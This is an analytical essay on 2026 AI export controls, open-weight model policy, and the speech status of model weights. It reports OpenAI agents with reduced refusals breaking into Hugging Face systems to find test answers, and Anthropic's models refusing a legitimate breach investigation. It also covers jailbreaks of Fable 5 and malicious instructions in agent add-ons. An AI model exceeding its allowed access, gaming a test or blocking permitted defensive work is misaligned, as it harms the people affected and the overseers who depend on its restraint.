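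If Anthropic is right, what the Amazon researchers obtained added almost nothing to what attackers already had. But the company had an incentive to reach that conclusion, and it tested only what those researchers had obtained, which may be less than a determined attacker could get. There was also evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute, where Xander Davies wrote on launch day that his team had extracted malicious answers from Fable 5 within a few hours, and after two more days could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether his findings influenced the order. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that no developer can prevent narrower ones.

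Critics also suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This is suggestive, but officials had also just received a warning from Amazon's chief executive, which gave them a respectable reason to act.

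### The terms of the withdrawal

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded the government.

Anthropic made all the known changes. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 would pass blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models so that officials could test them and their safeguards before release. It also promised to warn the government promptly about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for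 joint research.

It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the four criteria is again marginal risk, or how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The Amazon jailbreak would have scored very low on that criterion by Anthropic's account and rather high by Sacks's.

### Where the comparison with encryption fits

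Commentators quickly compared the order with the encryption controls of the 1990s. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had supported Bernstein's lawsuit, argued that the new controls raised the same concerns about free speech. William Reinsch, who was in charge of the Commerce Department's export controls when it took over encryption controls in 1996, drew on his experience in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*.

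The order was as broad as anything in the crypto wars. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but barred foreigners of every nationality. In *Emergency Pod*, former State Department official Chris McGuire, interviewed by Schneider (2026), complained that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let the chips used to make such models reach China. The order also hurt Americans, as the encryption controls had, because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign users.

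Much of the harm fell on people who had done nothing wrong. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access to the model overnight. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argued that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them. However, the interruption lasted less than three weeks, while the government restricted strong encryption for years.

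Reinsch worried mainly about foreign substitutes, and lists encryption, night-vision equipment and commercial satellites among the cases where strict American controls encouraged other countries to develop their own versions. In 2026 the French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau reacted to the shutdown by urging Europeans to back local companies such as Mistral AI.

The parallel with encryption is good but incomplete. A programmer in Finland with the right textbook could write encryption as strong as anything in America, so the controls protected very little. Foreign AI models, by contrast, have usually been some months behind the best American ones, and a control that delays attackers by a few months may be useful if defenders use the time. Reinsch thinks that too much control and too little are both harmful, that technical fixes never last, and that the best remaining option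 is to innovate faster, but he doesn't conclude that controls always fail.

### Where it does not fit

The order was easier to enforce than the controls on PGP, which prosecutors never managed to stop from spreading. In June 2026, a single letter ended access to two models worldwide in one evening. Anthropic had never published the weights, so its customers had no copies to keep, and the government had to deal with only one company.

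The government had this power only because Anthropic controlled access to its models. It could not have done the same to Kimi K2.7, which anyone could already download, even though Anthropic's tests suggested that the Chinese model could do what had alarmed officials. McGuire thought that if the government applied its reasoning consistently, it could not possibly permit an open-weight Mythos. Preventing such a release would require the government to act before publication, and it might have no means of stopping developers in other countries.

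The shutdown also gave supporters of open models one of their best practical arguments. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 lost it without warning because of a dispute it had no part in, whereas a hospital running a downloaded model could have kept using it. However, Anthropic could address the government's concern within weeks by adding a classifier for every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done.

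The settlement loosely resembles the Clipper chip, in that the government accepted a powerful technology once it had a built-in control. Fable's classifier shares one of Clipper's weaknesses, since an attacker it blocks can try a less restricted model. But customers may tolerate the classifier more readily than Clipper because it doesn't give the government a key to their messages.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

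It is far from clear that letting foreigners use Fable 5 is an export, since they receive only its answers, whereas a programmer who posted encryption code in 1996 was sending them the code itself. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if it "releases" the technology. According to *Harvard Law Review*, BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

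The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on a large number of its answers. But a foreigner can also, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from compiled object code, and the regulations don't count showing object code to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers, but hardly every conversation with every foreigner. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring foreign remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

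The company Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As in Bernstein's case, the government removed the immediate cause of the complaint before a court could settle the legal question.

### Whether weights are speech

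The courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to each other. People run a model's weights but hardly ever read them. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are therefore usually not protected. He compares weights to object code, which courts have mostly been unwilling to treat as speech.

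One objection is that researchers do learn from weights, by running and dissecting the model. Rozenshtein answers with an argument from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand somebody the padlock. If that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech about itself. This seems to answer the broadest version of the claim. It works less well when a laboratory publishes a small model mainly for others to study, and Rozenshtein accepts that there may be exceptions.

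The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues instead that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. In a more cautious comment that year, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned only that courts may find a constitutional problem with export controls on published weights.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, makes a better argument, based on what models produce rather than on whether anyone reads the weights. Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and he argues that AI companies also make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. Nobody reads the numbers in a music file either, but a government that banned the file would be restricting music. The comparison is imperfect because a music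 file always plays the same song, while a model may produce a history essay for one person and a working attack on a hospital for another.

Rozenshtein partly accepts this. He agrees that a government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is unreadable, and that a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. In 2024 he answered that most people use hosted models, so they don't need the weights. The June order weakens that answer because it cut off hosted access. American users might therefore have had a stronger claim against the order than a developer would have against a control on weights alone, although they lost access only as a side effect.

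A court could accept that model weights are speech and still uphold limits on distributing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. *The Open Weight Paradox* goes too far in claiming that limits on publishing code must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. The courts in both *Junger* and *Corley* chose a more lenient test. Under that test, the government would have a serious argument for restricting a model that could break into hospital computer systems.

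Judge Fletcher's objections in *Bernstein* to vague standards and missing deadlines may be more useful to AI companies than her view that source code is expression. The June letter gave no detailed reasons, and Rozenshtein called it "standardless". However, judges usually defer to the government on exports, and Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, expects them to uphold its decisions.

No American court is known to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon blacklist concerns retaliation for the company's own statements, not the legal status of weights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wants people outside the AI labs to bring test cases. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he urged them to stop relying on "code is speech" and to show that creating, distributing and using advanced AI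 are forms of expression.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

In early 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's R1, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning all imports of AI models from China and all exports of American models to China. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argued that many models would get past such bans, and recommended assessing the danger of each model before its release instead.

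The idea returned after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale and had used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Bessent then said sanctions were "on the table", along with the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. Fable 5 had been available for about 18 days before K3 was released, so distillation from it probably affected just the last part of K3's training.

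Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that the alleged offences were fraudulent access and evasion of chip controls, not the publication of weights. He doubts that the threatened measures would keep Americans from using the model. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would stop American companies from supplying it with controlled goods but would not stop anyone from downloading its files. The president's emergency economic powers do not extend to "informational materials", an exception courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions. The government could more easily bar its agencies from buying services based on Chinese models, or restrict the companies that host those models.

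Much of the American industry opposed limits on open weights. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s and credits their work with supporting most of the internet and parts of the US military. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories within days, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon. The letter's history is accurate, but it concerns software that users could inspect and repair. The signatories also included companies that sell the chips and services people need to run open models.

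In late July, restrictions on the Chinese models were still threats, and the rule that Commerce brought into force on 19 November dealt with chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, and for sending such chips to Thailand and four other countries, with an exception for many American companies. This may make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model, but it does not restrict Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released the same month and which Americans can run on their own chips.

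## The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026: who decides which defenders get capable AI

About two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic's models refused most requests for help from a company investigating a break-in, Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing open AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. People who distrust gatekeepers have cited the case ever since, though it supports some of their claims better than others.

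### The break-in and the refusals

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems and reached a few datasets and several login credentials. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. It had reduced the usual refusals of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model to test how well they could exploit software flaws. The models searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers.

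According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the breach affected it. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. Only then did OpenAI realise that both companies were investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face's staff had to search a log of more than 17,000 events, most of them failed attempts, to find out which credentials the agents had touched and which actions had done real damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried using leading hosted models. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives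 us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days they said it would usually take, and neither the log nor the credentials in it left the company.

Some later accounts gave GLM-5.2 a bigger role than Hugging Face did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that Hugging Face used it to detect the breach. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) claims that the company could analyse and repair the damage "only because of their access to open models". In Hugging Face's own account, an automated monitoring system detected the breach, and staff later used GLM-5.2 to read the log. Without the model they would have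 been slower, and a few days can matter a great deal during an attack, but the company did not say that the work would have been impossible.

### Blocked defenders and vetted defenders

The incident shows that a gatekeeper's rules can block a legitimate defender who urgently needs help. An investigator and an attacker may paste in the same code, so a filter that checks only the text of a request has little basis for telling them apart, and making it stricter blocks more of both.

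In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) partly blames the US government's threat of export controls for such limits. He also says Fable 5 would not proofread his article. He may be right about the threat, since Anthropic tightened Fable 5's filter before the model's return. But nobody has shown that this caused Hugging Face's trouble, and Opus also refused.

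The incident is much weaker as an argument about attackers. Hugging Face complained that its attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own staff were, and at that point it suspected either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. But the attacking models were OpenAI's closed models, and OpenAI itself had reduced their refusals. The incident therefore does not show that criminals have an advantage that only open models can offset. It doesn't help opponents of open weights either, because a ban would not have affected OpenAI's models and would have taken GLM-5.2 away from the defenders. If anything, it shows that a company can keep a model's weights private and still lose control of what the model does.

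Vetted access could also have met Hugging Face's need. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. This lets the company use OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If Hugging Face had belonged to a programme like this on 9 July, it might not have turned to GLM-5.2. The company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

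But a defender needs vetted access before the attack starts. This attack lasted four days, and Stenberg had waited weeks for access to Mythos Preview after Anthropic offered it. The AI company also still chooses who qualifies. And an investigator who doesn't yet know the culprit may have good reason not to send the evidence to anybody. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's hosted models, it would have sent the log, including the stolen credentials, to the company whose agents had stolen them. OpenAI turned out to be cooperative, but Hugging Face could not have known that at the time.

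Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an incident. This is sensible, though easier for a company whose staff work with open models every day. In a comment on the disclosure, one reader asked whether businesses without an expensive server were "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on "4 sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop computers. A hospital with two IT staff would probably do better with a hosted model and an approval process that works at weekends.

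Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded to the intrusion by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His business depends on people sharing open models. The intrusion is a strong reason to give every defender access, but publishing a model's weights also gives access to everyone else, which needs a separate argument.

### The open letter of 24 July

Many companies made that argument in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure. At the time, American officials were threatening measures against the maker of Kimi K3. China was also reportedly considering limits on exports of its open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*), although President Xi Jinping had championed openness in AI at a Shanghai conference a week earlier.

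Microsoft organised the letter (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). It had about 25 signatories at its launch (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*) and more than 270 by 3 August, including Amazon, which was missing from the early lists.

The signatories open the letter with open-source programmers and mention them twice more, once when discussing security and once to defend distillation. Most of the letter's other claims don't depend on open-source software ever having existed.

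| Claim | Basis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Open models can become a shared foundation, as open-source code did | Analogy with software | Fair for building on other people's work, weaker for sharing repairs |
| Transparency can be more secure than obscurity | Analogy with software | Thin evidence even for software, and weights are harder to inspect |
| Distillation continues a tradition of learning from existing technology | Analogy with software | Fair for the technique, irrelevant to fraudulent access |
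| Start-ups and universities can use advanced AI without training their own | Cost | Strong |
| Open models increase competition | Economics | Strong for hosting and applications, weaker for training, which few can afford |
| Customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier | Control | Strong, especially after the June shutdown |
| Defenders need models comparable to those of attackers | Offence-defence balance | Varies by field, and vetted access may be enough |

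The security analogy matters most because the signatories use it to present an admitted weakness as an advantage. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that publication also lets many more people test and strengthen the models. Outsiders can test them, but any improvement reaches only the people who choose to switch to the improved version.

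The letter's wording on this point is cautious: transparency "can be" more secure, and AI safety "may depend" on wider testing. Three days later the Linux Foundation, one of the signatories, made the stronger claim that transparency "has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity". It should probably have kept the letter's wording, given the recent security failures in OpenSSL and xz, both open-source projects.

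The Linux Foundation's comparison works better for the parts of an AI agent other than the model. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the program that feeds the model information and turns the model's output into actions. The harness is ordinary source code, so a programmer can read and change the line that lets an agent delete files without approval. Nvidia published a framework for building harnesses that people can test and audit, and the many-eyes claim applies to it about as well as to any other software.

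The argument about defenders repeats Altman's answer to Levy's 2015 Dr. Evil question, which was that many people with good AI can restrain the few who misuse it. Hugging Face's experience supports it only in part. The signatories say that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities", but Hugging Face reconstructed the attack with GLM-5.2 even though one of the attacking models was more capable than anything on sale. Reading the record of an attack is presumably easier than inventing one, but finding flaws before an attacker does may require comparable capabilities.

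Many signatories would also make money from open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run them. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge for hosting open models. The signatories also ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and some of the money for that would probably go to these companies. DoorDash and other customers benefit when AI gets cheaper. These interests don't make the claims false, and a company is a good source on whether it wants control over its own data. A chip maker's views on whether publishing models makes AI safer deserve more suspicion. But nonprofit groups such as EleutherAI also signed the letter.

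### Amodei's reply

Some people had accused Anthropic, which did not sign, of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied in an Anthropic statement on 27 July that the company had never advocated such a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that it hardly matters whether such a government publishes its weights, and that its most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this case because developers lose control of them. But the proposal under discussion was to stop American businesses from using Chinese models,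 and he isn't worried about legitimate businesses carrying out such attacks.

Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and act against smuggling
- act against distillation on an industrial scale
- require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed

He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses, and give customers more control. These are the claims that do not depend on the comparison with open-source software. He rejected the claims that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

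His example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* makes the same point about vaccines and concludes that the balance "generally favors attackers".

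The example refutes the claim that broad access always favours defenders, but "generally" goes too far in the other direction, as encryption shows. The example also doesn't show that current open models are dangerous in this way. The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit to beginners, though it used older models. Amodei wanted testing to settle the question.

The same testing rule may affect hosted and open models differently, though. Two models could contain the same information about dangerous viruses, yet the hosted one could pass because its filters block the worst requests. A realistic test of the open one has to remove its refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and the model could then fail. The different risks may justify the different results. But if developers may not publish a model that fails, the rule becomes a ban on open weights above a certain level of ability.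 Amodei mentioned modular training, which makes parts of a model removable, as a possible way to avoid this.

The tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the kind of evaluation that a testing law would make more common. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons was possible because it would be in China's interest.

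Anthropic has as much at stake commercially as the companies on the other side. It sells access to closed models and loses customers to cheap open ones. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. The measures he does support would hurt Chinese developers, who make most of the strongest open-weight models. He says he has held these views for years, and the security reasons for them may well be good. But his doubts about open models warrant much the same skepticism as Nvidia's enthusiasm for them.

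### Buterin and the present-day cypherpunks

Both sides in July were mostly companies arguing about markets and national security. The cypherpunks' own concern was that individuals should control the tools they depend on. The best-known defender of that idea today is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) fears that "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI" will undo the privacy people have just begun to gain from encrypted messaging. His own setup is close to what Hughes wanted in 1993. He runs an open-weight Qwen model on a laptop, keeps an offline copy of Wikipedia so that search engines collect less data about him, and confines the AI to folders he chooses.

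Buterin worries that even local models could contain backdoors, since almost all open models are only open-weight. He also criticises the "local open-source AI" scene for carelessness. Security researchers had found that about 15% of the add-ons they examined for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, contained malicious instructions. Buterin's own agent can read his messages but needs his approval for each message it sends to anyone else. He suggests letting an agent spend perhaps $100 a day without approval.

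His local model also isn't good enough for everything. When it repeatedly failed at a difficult piece of cryptographic programming, he gave the job to Claude, which got it right the first time. So he wants people to be able to use hosted models anonymously. They would pay for each request with a cryptographic proof that hides who they are and even whether two requests came from the same person. To deter misuse, an abusive request could cost the sender money, and an AI model agreed on beforehand would judge whether the request was abusive.

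This is a clever way to punish misuse without identifying anyone, but it would not have helped Hugging Face much. A judge that sees only the text has the same difficulty as Anthropic's filter, and might have fined the investigators for submitting attack code. A rich attacker might also just pay the fines and continue.

Buterin's broader answer is to make attacks less effective. In *d/acc*, he calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means developing defensive technology faster than offensive technology without giving more power to a central authority (Buterin, 2025). He criticises people who want decentralised AI but neglect defence. If attack is easy, he argues, they will get either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and stays in power.

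*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies this to a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. Scott Alexander, who criticised OpenAI in 2015, helped write the scenario. Buterin replied that defenders would also have advanced AI. He described three measures that together might sharply reduce how many people each infected person infects: cleaner indoor air (by a factor of 4), immediate warnings to people who are infected (by a factor of 3), and stronger immune defences (by a factor of 1.5).

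4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Someone with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population without immunity. Dividing that by 18 gives about 0.83, so each case leads to less than one new case and the outbreak dies out. But the factors are guesses. If they were 2, 2 and 1.2, the total reduction would be 4.8-fold, and each case would still lead to about three more.

A real weakness in Amodei's example is that it assumes defenders start work after they have identified the virus, while clean air works against viruses that nobody has seen before. But installing air-cleaning equipment in millions of buildings could take many years, so Buterin's plan is also a reason to delay publishing a model that is dangerous in biology until the work is well advanced. Buterin accepts something like this. He warns against an "open source bad" mentality, because defence becomes hopeless when one group gets far ahead of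 everyone else, but he does not think that speeding up advanced AI becomes good just because someone does it in the open. He would prefer superintelligent AI to arrive later.

Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, is more optimistic about software. He argues that programmers should not give up open source, even though AI is good at finding flaws. He thinks the cypherpunk project has always depended on defence being easier than attack online, and he expects AI to restore that advantage after a difficult transition. One reason is formal verification, in which a programmer, or now an AI, writes a mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended and a computer checks the proof.

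He acknowledges that such proofs can fail. Programmers may verify only part of a system, or forget to state a property that matters. Proofs about encryption also assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. If an AI solves it, the proof remains correct but the messages become readable, which is why the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding are so awkward for this programme.

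For misuse that better defences don't prevent, Buterin prefers legal liability, mainly for the person who uses the AI, since that person decides what it does. He accepts that some users will be anonymous or too poor to pay, and would consider making developers and hosting companies liable too. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over while causing a catastrophe, to encourage them to secure it. If the July incident had been much worse, that rule would have made Hugging Face pay for an attack by OpenAI's models. The rule might well improve security, but it would be hard on a small organisation that had taken reasonable care.

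If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's computing power for AI by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless three international bodies renewed its approval every week. May and Hughes would probably have hated this, but Buterin tries to limit the gatekeepers' power by making the approval apply to every chip or to none, so that officials could not single out one company, as the Commerce Department did with its June letter to Anthropic. He would also exempt consumer hardware, so people could keep running models on their own laptops during the pause.
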